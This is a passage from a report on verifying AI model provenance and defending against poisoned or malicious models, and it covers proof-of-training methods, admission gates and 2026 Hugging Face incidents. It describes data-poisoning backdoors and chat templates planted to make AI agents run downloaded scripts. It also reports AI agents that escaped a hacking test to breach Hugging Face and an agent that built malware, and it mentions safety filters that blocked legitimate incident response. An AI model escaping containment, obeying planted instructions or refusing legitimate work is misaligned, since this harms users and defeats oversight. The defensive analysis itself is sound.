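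An earlier dispute ended less clearly. In *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (July 2025), Yoon, Chun and colleagues accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro MoE model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B. They measured how widely the weights vary in each layer's attention matrices, which help the model relate words to each other, and compared how this spread changes from layer to layer in different models. The two models had an average correlation of 0.927, while most other pairs were between 0.3 and 0.7. According to zhangxinyue (2025), Huawei's code also contained a Qwen copyright notice.

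Huawei denied the claim, saying that it had developed and trained Pangu independently on its own chips and that it follows open-source licences (The Star, *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*, 2025). The copyright notice shows that Huawei reused some of Qwen's code, which Qwen's licence may well allow, but it doesn't show that Huawei reused the weights.

The correlation is harder to dismiss, because Yoon and colleagues did compare it with other pairs. But they compared only twelve models, and some pairs within the Qwen family correlated at about 0.9. Their method also reduces each matrix to a single number, so a similar training recipe might explain part of the match. The Decoder reports that the accusers' analysis later disappeared from GitHub. Huawei doesn't seem to have held a public verification like Upstage's, so the question remains open.

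### What an ancestry test can miss

Tests of weights and tests of answers can disagree without either being wrong.

| Weights | Answers | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | Similar | The models share an ancestor |
| Similar | Different | The models share an ancestor, but one had a lot of further training |
| Different | Similar | Distillation, similar training data, or an attempt to disguise the weights |
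| Different | Different | No sign of a relationship between these two models |

Distillation is the hardest case for a deployer. The teacher's faults and licence still matter, but a test of weights will find no connection if the developer trained the new model from random weights. A test of answers might find a connection, but it can't easily distinguish distillation from training on similar text.

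A tester also needs the right model to compare against. If the parent is private, or its publisher has deleted it, no test can identify it. Even a correct match can mislead. ReferralSum's first card named Granite as the parent. If the clinic had compared ReferralSum's weights with Granite's, it would probably have found a strong match, because both halves of the anonymous merged model descend from Granite. The clinic might then have accepted the card, although it left out the ancestor that carried the backdoor. The merged model would probably have matched even more closely, but the clinic had no reason to include it in the comparison.

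Finally, confirming a model's parent doesn't show that later changes were harmless. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that even well-meant fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a relatively safe model. Planting a backdoor may take no more training than an ordinary fine-tune, and ordinary fine-tunes scored 0.98 or more against their parents in most of Thakur and Khoury's comparisons. So the backdoored Qwen3 models described in the previous section would presumably match Qwen3 as well as the clean ones do.

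## Can a developer prove how a model was trained?

The clinic can check that it has the consultancy's files, and it can compare their weights with Granite's. But the consultancy also claims in the rewritten card that it trained ReferralSum on 18,400 real letters and 6,000 synthetic ones, and no check so far shows that the weights came from that training. A signature doesn't help, because the consultancy could sign a false claim.

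Several methods can provide some evidence. They differ mainly in whom the clinic has to trust.

### Signed build records

Many software developers build their programs on a hosted platform that signs a record of each build. SLSA defines a standard format for these records. A record gives the hash of the finished file, the platform that produced it, the settings, the source code and other inputs, and the start and finish times. One for ReferralSum might look like this, with invented values:

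```
output      weights-1.safetensors, e27d...03
            weights-2.safetensors, 1f88...ba
platform    train.example-cloud.com
script      finetune.py, commit 52be...a7
inputs      harbour-ml/med-blend-8b, commit 7c41e09...
            real-letters, 90dd...16
            synthetic-letters, c3a4...5f
settings    one round, adapter, random seed 41
time        3 March 2026, 09:12 to 15:40
```

This record would have exposed the engineer's mistake, because the platform lists the parent model it loaded rather than relying on someone's memory. The record could still be incomplete, because SLSA only requires platforms to make their best effort to list every input, and a training script can download another file while it runs.

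The clinic also has to trust whoever runs the training platform. At SLSA's lowest build level, a record only has to exist. At the second level, a hosted platform signs the record, and at the third, the platform must also keep the signing key out of reach of the developer's build steps. This works well if the consultancy rents its training platform from another company, but a large developer that trains on its own machines would be vouching for itself. An insider who can interfere with a training run, as the ByteDance intern reportedly did, may be able to interfere with the record too.

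### Committing to the training data

A build record can identify a dataset by its hash, but a hash doesn't help someone much if they can't see the dataset, and the consultancy can't hand over patients' letters. Meiklejohn and colleagues propose a way for a developer to answer questions about individual items in a dataset without revealing the rest.

The developer arranges the items in a Merkle tree, the structure that Sigstore's public log uses, and publishes the root hash, for example in an AI bill of materials. This commits the developer to the set, since changing any item would change the root. The developer can then prove that a letter was in the set the same way Sigstore proves that a signature is in its log.

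Proving that a letter was not in the set is harder. If the developer sorts the items alphabetically, it can show that "Martin" is missing by showing that "Marsh" and "Mason" are next to each other, but this reveals two patients' names. Meiklejohn and colleagues avoid this in two ways:

- A secret key determines each item's position. The positions look random, but the developer can prove that it worked one out correctly without revealing the key.
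- Each position holds a hash of the item combined with a random number, so nobody can identify a neighbouring item by hashing likely guesses.

When someone asks about a document, the developer calculates its position, proves that the position is right, and shows either that the document is there or that the position is empty. Committing to 100 million items took 96 seconds, and each proof took tens of microseconds to make or check. Someone who fine-tunes an image model could use this to prove that they added none of the pictures on an artist's list, and leave questions about the base model to its developer.

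The method finds only exact matches, so proof that a poisoned document is absent doesn't rule out a copy with one extra comma.

A more serious problem is that the commitment alone doesn't show that the model was trained on this set. The consultancy could commit to 24,400 harmless letters, train on something else, and still answer every question about the committed set correctly. Meiklejohn and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest addressing it with secure hardware or a proof of training.

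### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can run a program in a protected area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or change. A developer could use one for training as follows:

1. The processor hashes the training program as it loads it.
2. The program hashes the parent model, the data and the settings as it reads them.
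3. The program trains the model and hashes the finished weights.
4. The processor signs all these hashes with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for.

The clinic checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of the files it knows. Research tools for this kind of attestation include Laminator, Atlas and AICert, from Mithril Security, which also made PoisonGPT. The program could also build the Merkle tree as it reads the data, which would tie the commitment to the training run.

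Somebody still has to read the program, because if it hashes one dataset and trains on another, the processor will sign the misleading result. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) describes this approach as fast but notes that it requires trust in the chip's manufacturer and in the design of the protected area. Researchers have broken into such areas through side channels, working out secrets from clues such as timing. A dishonest developer is well placed to try this, since it may have the machine in its own building for months. If it obtained the signing key, it could sign any false training history.

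A fine-tune like ReferralSum's can run on one machine, but the first round of training for a large model uses thousands of chips, and every chip and connection would need protection.

### Rerunning parts of the training

Without secure hardware, a developer can still keep enough records for somebody else to repeat parts of the training. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, call these records a training transcript. It contains the data in the order the developer used them, the code and settings, and the checkpoints saved during training. Repeating everything would take as much computation as the original training, so an auditor picks a few segments, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and checks whether it leads to the next checkpoint.

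The result is never exactly the same, because of small differences in how hardware calculates. The auditor therefore measures the error relative to how far the weights moved during the segment:

error = (distance between the rerun's result and the reported checkpoint) / (average distance the two moved from the previous checkpoint)

If both moved 10 units and ended 0.2 units apart, the error is 0.02. If the developer invented the checkpoint and the two moved in unrelated directions, the error would be about 1.4.

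A few reruns can easily miss a false segment. If 10 of 1,000 segments are false and the auditor reruns 50, the chance of picking at least one false segment is about 40%. Choi and colleagues therefore add a test that is cheap enough to use on every segment. It relies on their finding that a language model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it. For each text they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen texts − loss on this text

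where loss measures how badly the model predicts. In experiments with GPT-2 and the Pythia models, memorisation was highest at the checkpoint straight after the model had trained on the text, and then faded. The effect was clearer in a model with 1 billion weights than in one with 70 million.

The auditor can also use memorisation to estimate how much of the claimed data the developer skipped. Suppose the auditor measures how much each text's memorisation rose during a segment, and sets a threshold that 10% of unseen texts fall below. If only 2% of the claimed training texts fall below that threshold, the developer skipped at most about 20% (2/10) of them.

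A developer could also fake a transcript by starting from the finished weights and calling them random, or by making up data that steer the weights towards a chosen result. To prevent this, Choi and colleagues have the developer commit to a random seed before training. The seed fixes the starting weights and the order of the data.

These checks help with the dispute over Solar, in which Upstage disclosed training logs and checkpoints. Logs are easy to invent. Checkpoints are stronger evidence, because if Upstage had started from GLM, the earliest ones should have looked like GLM. Reruns from a starting point that Upstage had committed to in advance would be even stronger.

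The tests can use as little as 1.3% of the computing power of the original training. But the auditor has to see the data and weights, so the consultancy would need the hospitals' permission to share their letters. Choi and colleagues don't claim that their tests are provably secure, and they accept that an auditor will almost certainly miss a false transcript that differs from the truth in only a few items. An auditor would probably not notice if a developer left 250 poisoned documents off the list. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) points out that the method also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, because the developer doesn't know all the data before training starts.

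### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof shows that somebody did a calculation correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. This can work because checking a calculation is often easier than doing it. Suppose a developer claims that A × B = C:

```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8         43 50
```

The checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 3. Multiplying B by them gives (23, 31), and multiplying A by that gives (85, 193). Multiplying C by 1 and 3 gives the same result, so the claim passes. If the developer had written 51 instead of 50 in C, the last number would have been 196 and the results would not have matched. For large tables, this check takes far less work than multiplying A by B again.

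Training consists largely of such multiplications. Real systems check them with a related technique called sumcheck and use commitments to keep the numbers hidden. For steps that aren't simple arithmetic, the developer proves that each input and its output appear together in a table of correct answers.

The proofs are quick to check but slow to make. Xia and colleagues explain that provers calculate with whole numbers that can be 256 bits long, while AI chips are designed for 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. A proof also has to account for every intermediate value. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the prover allocated about 2.9 terabytes of graphics memory in total. This was possible on an 80-gigabyte card only because the prover handled one layer at a time.

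### What ZKPROV proves

Namazi, Nemecek and Ayday (2025), in *ZKPROV*, try to avoid most of this cost by leaving out the training steps. In their system, an authority such as a hospital signs a description of its dataset, which includes a root hash. A provider fine-tunes a model and attaches a proof to each answer it gives. The proof covers four statements:

- The hospital signed the description of the dataset.
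- The provider's list of weight changes equals the fine-tuned weights minus the parent's weights.
- For each layer, the provider correctly multiplied the weight changes by a list of challenge numbers linked to the signed description, and added up the results.
- The proof belongs to this question and this answer.

The four statements don't support Namazi and colleagues' claim of a statistical guarantee that the model could not have reached its state without the claimed data. Suppose fine-tuning on the hospital's letters changes two weights by 0.05 and −0.03, and the challenge numbers are 2 and 1. Multiplying each change by its challenge number and adding the results gives 0.07. If the provider secretly trained on other data and the changes were −0.01 and 0.04, the sum would be 0.02, and the provider could prove that this was correct too. The user can't know which changes the hospital's letters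 would have caused.

In Namazi and colleagues' formal security analysis of ZKPROV, a provider commits forgery only by using a description that the authority never signed. Training on the wrong data while holding a properly signed description doesn't count as forgery. The proof also doesn't show that the fine-tuned model wrote the answer. Namazi and colleagues suggest combining ZKPROV with other systems that prove how a model was trained and that it produced a given answer.

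The test ran on a MacBook Air, using Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned on 800 medical examples. The paper reports that making a proof for 32 layers took 1.45 seconds, but elsewhere it gives 122 seconds and doesn't explain the difference. Either time is short, but the proof doesn't cover any of the training.

### The largest training run proved so far

*zkLoRA* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves the training itself, but only one step at a time. The proof covers the model's prediction for one example, the calculation of how to improve it, and the update to a small adapter. Generating the proof took 122 seconds for a model with 3 billion weights and 249 seconds for one with 13 billion, plus 156 to 554 seconds for the cryptographic commitments. Checking the proof took less than 4 seconds. According to Xia and colleagues, proving a step takes about 1,000 times as long as running it.

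The consultancy trained an adapter on 24,400 letters. At one letter per step, the proofs would take about 34 to 70 days on a single graphics card, not counting the commitments. If the consultancy saved the weights after every step, many cards could work on the proofs at once. So proving a small fine-tune looks possible but would take a lot of computing time, and Liao and colleagues did not prove a full run of this length.

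In *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025) claim to combine the proofs of every step in a fine-tuning run into one certificate, at 17 to 31 seconds per step. Xia and colleagues list the model's size as not reported, so it's hard to say how large the run was.

Training that updates all of a model's weights is harder to prove than adapter training. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system, needed 882 seconds per step for an image model with only 10.1 million weights. Nobody seems to have proved the full first round of training for a large language model. If proving that also took 1,000 times as long as the training itself, a month-long run would take about 83 years to prove on the same hardware.

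The "PoT" in *zkLLMPoT* stands for "proof of training", but the method proves how well the finished model predicts a piece of text. The developer commits to the weights before an auditor chooses the text, so the developer can't train on the test. The proof takes an estimated 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training took. This would be useful for checking a model's score when its weights are secret, but a developer could also give a valid proof of a good score for a backdoored model.

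| System | What the developer proves | Model size (weights) | Time to make the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One full training step | 10.1 million | 882 s, plus 218 s for commitments |
| zkLoRA | One adapter step on one example | 3 to 13 billion | 122 to 249 s, plus 156 to 554 s for commitments |
| zkLLMPoT | A score on text the auditor chose | 1.1 to 13 billion | 41 to 131 s, plus commitments |
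| ZKPROV | A signed dataset description and consistent weight changes | 8 billion | 1.45 s or 122 s |

Developers can also prove narrower claims about their data. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes ZkAudit, in which the developer first proves that the committed data and weights belong to the same training run. Auditors can then request further calculations, and the developer proves that the results are correct.

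### Choosing between the methods

| Method | What the clinic has to trust | Cost | Who sees the data | Scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed build record | The training platform | Very low | The platform, and no outsider | Any size |
| Data commitment | The developer's word that it trained on this set | 96 s for 100 million items | Only the developer | Probably billions of items |
| Secure hardware | The chip's manufacturer and the training program | Low | Only the developer | Limited by the available hardware |
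| Training transcript | The auditor, and tests without a proof of security | From 1.3% of the training computation | The auditor | Memorisation test shown at 1 billion weights |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | The cryptography and the software that checks the proof | About 1,000 times the original step | Only the developer | One adapter step at 13 billion weights |

A build record from a rented platform is the obvious choice for ReferralSum because it costs almost nothing and would have caught the real mistake. A zero-knowledge proof makes more sense when the model is small enough and neither side trusts the other or any third party.

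Whichever method the consultancy uses, the clinic also has to check that the evidence applies to the weights it downloaded. The proof systems that Xia and colleagues measured work on versions of a model whose weights are whole numbers or have a fixed number of decimal places. A proof about one of these versions doesn't automatically cover the ordinary 16-bit files or the 4-bit copy on the clinic's laptop.

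### Why a proven history can still contain poison

If the consultancy could prove every step of its fine-tuning, the clinic would know that fine-tuning med-blend on the 24,400 letters produced ReferralSum. But the proof would start from med-blend's weights, which already contained the backdoor. The anonymous account and the developers of the models it merged would also have to prove their own work.

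Even a complete chain of proofs, back to the first random weights, wouldn't rule out poisoned data. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor. An honest developer who collected those documents from the web would hash them with the rest of the data, train on them and produce a valid proof. A signature on the dataset doesn't solve this. Namazi and colleagues assume that the signing authority is honest, but an honest hospital can sign a dataset without noticing that somebody has added letters to it.

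A proof of training makes some attacks much harder. The undetectable backdoors that Goldwasser and colleagues built rely on control of the weights or the random numbers. A proof that covers the whole training run, with a random seed the developer couldn't choose, would remove both kinds of control. The attacker would then have to plant the backdoor through the training data, and Kaneko's result suggests that such a backdoor is easier to detect.

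Proof of how a model was trained is also useful after someone discovers poisoned data. If a hospital finds planted letters in its archive two years later, the consultancy can check them against its commitment and prove to the clinic whether those exact letters were in the training set. Without that record, the clinic would have to rely on the consultancy's memory of which letters it used.

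## What should be checked before a model is deployed?

An organisation that downloads a model rarely gets a proof of how it was trained. It usually has a model card, some hashes and perhaps a signature, and must decide from these whether the model may run near its customers' or patients' data. To make such decisions consistently, it can use an admission gate, a set of checks that every outside model must pass before entering its systems. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) proposes one.

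### How an admission gate works

The gate takes the model's files and two sets of signed claims, which include the files' hashes. Training claims describe how the developer made the model, including the datasets, code, software versions, settings and hardware. Release claims describe how to use the model safely. They cover the file format, whether the repository contains custom code, the results of security scans and basic tests, and the permissions the model needs, such as network access.

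The gate then works through up to four steps:

1. It checks the file formats and refuses unsafe ways of loading them.
2. It verifies any signatures and attestations.
3. It scans the files without running them.
4. For a risky model, it can also use reports from a security tool that watches the model load in isolation. An unexpected attempt to contact the internet would be a bad sign.

Finally, the gate allows, quarantines or blocks the model and records why. In one example from Tan and colleagues, a team downloads an unsigned model in a format that can run code. The gate quarantines the model and lists what the team needs to get it released, such as a signature or a copy in a safer format. If the model starts an unexpected program when the team test-loads it in isolation, the gate can block it.

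Models that pass these checks can still reach only the files and network connections they need, and a central log records what they do. These precautions matter because scanning files can't reliably detect a backdoor, as Tan and colleagues acknowledge.

CoSAI recommends a similar procedure, in which the deploying organisation writes a deployment policy, checks the signer against it, and only then checks the files. The policy can also include rules unrelated to signatures, such as a ban on a risky file format.

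Nobody knows yet how well the gate works, because *Attesting LLM Pipelines* is a four-page position paper with a plan for testing but no results. Tan and colleagues intend to count a step of an attack as covered if it triggers at least one rule. A gate that quarantined every unsigned model would do well on that measure, but reviewers would have to do all the work of sorting harmful models from harmless ones. Tan and colleagues also plan to count false alarms on harmless models and exceptions to the policy, which would be more useful to a hospital deciding whether the gate is practical to use.

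Hashing is quick, so the computing time is probably small for most models. Staff time is likely to cost more. If a hospital considers 30 models a year and 25 of them need a two-hour review, the reviews will take 50 hours of staff time.

### Why genuine files can be unsafe to load

A signature can show who released a file, but the file may still be dangerous to open. The oldest problem is pickle, a format that many PyTorch models have used for their weights. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding data in memory, and these can include running a program. The security company Rapid7 found attackers using pickle files on Hugging Face to install remote access trojans, which let them control the victim's computer.

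Safetensors, a newer format, stores only the weights and a description of them. PyTorch 2.6 and later versions block by default the kind of pickle attack used in one of the November incidents below.

Some repositories also contain Python files, for example because the model has a new architecture that standard software doesn't support. Hugging Face's Transformers library is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code setting. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) studied this practice on several hubs and call it a critical security concern in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*. Storing the weights as safetensors doesn't help, because the custom code can run before the weights load.

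Turning off trust_remote_code has not always been enough either. In June 2026, Pluto Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker run code from a model's configuration file even with the setting off, according to SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x of the Transformers library, Tarre (2026) reports in *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*. A hospital that followed the official advice could have infected its own machine just by loading a model to examine it. The gate should therefore also check the version of the loading software, and the first load should take place on a machine with no patient data or passwords.

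Chat templates are easier to overlook. A language model reads a conversation as one long text, and the template is a small program that assembles this text before every reply. A template can add words that never appear in the chat window, such as an instruction to answer in French. Düzgün (2026) explains in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* that programs such as llama.cpp run templates in a restricted environment that keeps them from accessing the operating system directly. But a malicious template can still do harm if the text it adds leads the model or the user to run a command.

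A GGUF file can also hide an entire program after the last weights, because software that loads the file ignores anything there. The file still works normally, and the program does nothing until something else starts it. The safetensors loader rejects files with extra data at the end.

| Risk | Does using safetensors remove it? | What else helps |
|---|---|---|
| Code in a pickle file | Yes | PyTorch 2.6 or later with its default setting |
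| Custom Python files | No | Leaving trust_remote_code off, or reading the files first |
| Malicious chat template | No | Replacing it with one that somebody has reviewed |
| Program hidden after the weights | Yes | A scanner that checks where the model data should end |
| Backdoor in the weights | No | The partial tests described earlier |

Hubs also scan uploads for malware, but a clean result is weak evidence that a file is safe. *Reverse Shell Malware Disguised as Qwen2 Model on Hugging Face* (2026) describes a fake Qwen2 model that gave an attacker remote control of the user's machine. The fake model stayed on the site for three days in March and was downloaded 108 times. Every scanner on the site had either reported no issue or not finished. Checking the file size would have raised suspicion, because the file was only 10.2 kilobytes and even a model with 500 million weights normally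 takes up about a gigabyte.

### What happened on Hugging Face in 2026

In May, an account named Open-OSS published an imitation of OpenAI's Privacy Filter model on Hugging Face. Its model card was almost identical to OpenAI's, according to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026). Windows users who ran its loading script installed a program that stole their data. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the repository reached the top of Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes within 18 hours. The attackers probably inflated these numbers to make the repository look trustworthy, so the number of victims is unknown.

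The breach that Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July was an attack on the hub itself. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI agents uploaded a malicious dataset that ran code on one of the company's servers, and from there they reached internal datasets and credentials. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* summarises later findings that the agents had escaped from a test of hacking ability at OpenAI and were apparently looking for the answers. They spent about two and a half days in Hugging Face's systems and obtained permissions to change some things there.

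The company found that the material the agents reached included five customer datasets, but it found no evidence that the agents had tampered with public models. Deployers seem to have been lucky, because the hub's own hashes and badges offer little protection against an intruder inside it.

The fake Qwen2 models of September and October probably affected more people. In *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену*, Antipov (2026) reports that Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven accounts, with more than 32,000 downloads. The repositories imitated small test versions of Qwen2 and targeted people who run models on servers with graphics cards. If the user had turned on `trust_remote_code`, the server began mining cryptocurrency for the attacker. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

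The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads and contained no model. The hub's scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the harmful code was ordinary Python. Pluto Security estimates that the attacker earned about $5,000. The download count doesn't show how many servers were infected, but the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining together and stop about six minutes later.

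The campaign continued after the accounts were removed, with 19 more repositories appearing within days. One later version could break out of a container, a common way to isolate a program from the rest of a server. This is a good reason to load a model for the first time on a separate machine.

On 24 November, an AI agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 published a fake version of Meta's Llama that stole passwords and access keys from servers. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that the agent's first test exposed its own keys. Five hours later, the same account published a second fake, which had no weights and drew no warning from Hugging Face. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog, the security company that discovered the campaign, knows of no real victims. Nobody has identified the person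 directing the agent.

Three days later, Düzgün published the results of a scan of all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. The scan found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts, with 2,428 downloads in total.

Two of the five models, from an account called Mir2k, had a remote access trojan hidden after the weights. Their chat templates were harmless at first, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). On 26 November, the account replaced the templates, and the models began every answer with a command that would start the trojan if the user ran it. The other three models came from an account called timdedid. When a user's message contained a common phrase, their template gave any AI agent capable of running commands an instruction to download and run a script.

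Hugging Face had disabled all five by 29 November. But KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) compared hashes and found that one of the files was still available from Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. A hospital that keeps a list of its models' hashes can search it for the hash of a newly reported file, whatever the file is called.

The scan checked for particular tricks in the repositories that were online on one day, after Hugging Face had already removed many of the other repositories described here. It therefore doesn't show how common malicious models are.

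| Incident | What would have stopped it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|
| Fake Privacy Filter (May) | Checking the account name on OpenAI's website | A complete model card, or a high download count |
| Breach of Hugging Face (July) | A publisher's own signature, if the agents had altered a model | Hashes or badges that only the hub provides |
| Fake Qwen2 models (October) | Leaving trust_remote_code off, and for the most popular one, checking that there were any weights | The hub's scanners |
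| AI agent's models (24 November) | Leaving trust_remote_code off, with an up-to-date PyTorch and restricted templates | For the second fake, scanning for pickle files |
| Mir2k's models (27 November) | Reading the template, and checking for data after the weights | Antivirus programs, pickle scanners and a ban on custom code |
| timdedid's models (27 November) | Reading the template, or not letting the agent run commands | Pickle scanners and a ban on custom code |

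In every case except the breach, users received exactly the files that the attacker had uploaded, so comparing their hashes with those on the download page would have found nothing. Pinning would have helped with Mir2k's models, but only by luck. Someone who had pinned a version from before 26 November would still have the trojan on their disk, but not the template that contained the request to start it. Someone who had checked the template once and then kept loading the model by name would have received the new template. The gate therefore has to check every new version, even if only a small text file has changed.

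Accepting only models signed by known publishers would have blocked all the malicious repositories in the table, but it would also block models from nearly all honest volunteers.

### A hospital chooses a model

Suppose a hospital wants to summarise discharge letters on offline laptops. A university has released Fenmoor 8B, a fictional open model, as signed 16-bit safetensors files. These files are too large for the laptops, but a volunteer has published a 4-bit GGUF copy that staff have tried at home and like.

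The hospital's security team gathers the following evidence about the copy.

| Question | What the team found | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Who published it? | A volunteer account with 300 other conversions | A signature, or a real name |
| Are these the exact files? | The hash matches the one on the download page | The same hash from a separate source |
| Which models does it descend from? | The card names Fenmoor 8B, and the weights match it closely | The conversion settings and the calibration file |
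| What data and methods trained it? | The university's card lists the datasets and training stages | Proof that the list is accurate |
| Is it safe to load? | No custom code, and nothing after the weights, but two lines in the chat template aren't in the university's version | An explanation of the two lines |

The hospital would have to take the volunteer's word for the conversion. The close match between the weights can't rule out a small deliberate change, and nobody can rebuild the copy exactly without the calibration file. The two extra lines may repair a formatting fault, and none of this suggests that the volunteer is dishonest.

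It doesn't need to, because the original is available and signed. The team should rebuild the copy:

1. Download the university's 16-bit weights, about 16 gigabytes, and verify that the signer is the one named on the university's own website.
2. Convert them to 4 bits with an up-to-date version of llama.cpp, on a machine the hospital controls.
3. Use the university's chat template, after reading it.
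4. Test the new copy on the hospital's own letters.
5. Record the hashes of the finished files, and install only those files on the laptops.

This would probably take a day or two, mostly for the testing. The hospital would no longer have to trust the volunteer, but it would still have to trust the university and whoever wrote the text the university trained on. The team should therefore consider what a backdoor could do in this job. A laptop with no internet connection can't send letters to an outsider, but a summary could still leave out an allergy, so a nurse should check the summaries for missing allergies.

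With different evidence, the team should decide differently.

| Decision | When it makes sense |
|---|---|
| Accept | The university signs its own 4-bit copy, or someone the hospital trusts has rebuilt the volunteer's file exactly, and the copy passes the loading checks and the hospital's tests |
| Restrict | Staff only want to try the volunteer's copy on made-up letters, on a separate computer with no network connection |
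| Rebuild | The copy's history has gaps, but the hospital can verify the original |
| Reject | The template contains hidden instructions, the file has a program after its weights, or the copy turns out to have a different parent from the one on the card |

The hardest case is when nobody can verify the original model, perhaps because its developer is anonymous or has deleted it. Rebuilding the model is then pointless. If the model is much better than the alternatives, the hospital might still use it for a low-risk job such as sorting catering requests. For discharge letters, it should choose a slightly worse model with a known history.

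The team should also decide in advance who may overrule the gate. A manager who has promised a new tool by Friday will want the model released from quarantine, and whoever approves the release should have to sign the record.

### When there is no file to check

If the hospital uses a model through a provider's service, it can't do most of these checks, and it usually can't read the chat template either. The provider's servers load the model, so the provider takes on the risk of opening a malicious file. Providers can make mistakes too, as when Google's Vertex AI deployed a model that researchers had uploaded under an abandoned account name.

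The hospital therefore has to ask the provider where the model came from. If the service offers somebody else's open model, the hospital should ask for the exact repository and full commit identifier, and ask whether the provider verified a signature before loading the files. If the model is the provider's own, the hospital can ask for the documentation required by the EU's AI Act, where the Act applies.

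CoSAI also wants customers to verify attestations for hosted models. A provider could supply a signed statement with the hash of its weights, but the customer can't tell whether the server is running those weights unless secure hardware signs a record of what the server loaded.

The contract has to provide some of the protection that pinning gives a downloaded model. It should specify a fixed version and how long the provider will keep it available, and require notice of any change. The definition of "change" should include quantization and new hidden instructions as well as new weights, because any of these can alter the model's answers.

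The hospital can check this promise by giving the service the same test letters every month. Suppose 455 of 500 summaries listed every medicine in January, but only 430 did in February. Comparing the results letter by letter, the team finds that 40 summaries have become worse and 15 better. If nothing had changed, random variation would produce about as many of one as of the other:

z = (40 − 15) / √(40 + 15) ≈ 3.4

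A split this uneven would happen by chance only about one time in 1,000, so something has probably changed. The test can't show whether the provider replaced the weights or edited an instruction, but it gives the hospital a reason to ask. The test would probably miss a new backdoor.

The hospital can still run ancestry tests that compare answers, and it can also limit the model's permissions because it controls what happens to the model's output. For example, an agent without access to the patient database can't leak its contents, regardless of who trained the model.

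A service can also block urgent requests. While investigating the July breach, Hugging Face first tried commercial models, but the providers' safety filters blocked its requests because the logs were full of real attack commands. It switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company. It advises others to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". An organisation that relies on a service for urgent work should therefore complete its pre-deployment checks on a downloadable substitute in advance.

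### What the checks cost small publishers and users

Signing a model and saving its weights as safetensors takes little effort, but other rules are harder for small publishers to meet. A research group with a new architecture may have to include custom code until standard software supports its model, and a strict check would block the model. A volunteer who is new to the hub can sign everything and still be unknown to every hospital. If many organisations accept only familiar signers, downloads will shift towards large companies, whatever the quality of their models.

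False alarms could also hurt small publishers. A large company can telephone the hub to have one corrected, but a volunteer may wait weeks or give up. If a hub's scanner wrongly flagged one in every 1,000 harmless models, a scan of 3.27 million repositories would produce about 3,270 false alarms. The scan in November found five malicious models. A hospital that checks 30 models a year would get one false alarm about every 33 years at the same error rate, so it can use a much stricter scanner than a hub can.

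Model hubs can run some checks once for all their users. CoSAI suggests that hubs verify signatures between upload and download, and reject models that are suspicious or include files the signature doesn't cover. Hubs could also show changes to a chat template as prominently as changes to the weights. The breach in July gives large deployers a reason to repeat the checks themselves, but for most users, checks by the hub would be better than none.

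People who run models at home without a security team can avoid most of the attacks described here by downloading from the developer's own repository, leaving trust_remote_code off, and never running a command that a model suggests unless they understand it. They can also scan GGUF files with gguf-radar, a free tool from Düzgün that looks for malicious templates and hidden data and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Düzgün has an obvious interest in recommending it, and there seems to be no independent test of how much it misses.

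This advice is less useful to people who want a model with its refusals removed. The original developer usually doesn't offer one, so these users have to get it from a stranger. All five models in the November scan were advertised as "uncensored". Their most practical protection is probably to run the model on a separate computer that holds nothing worth stealing.
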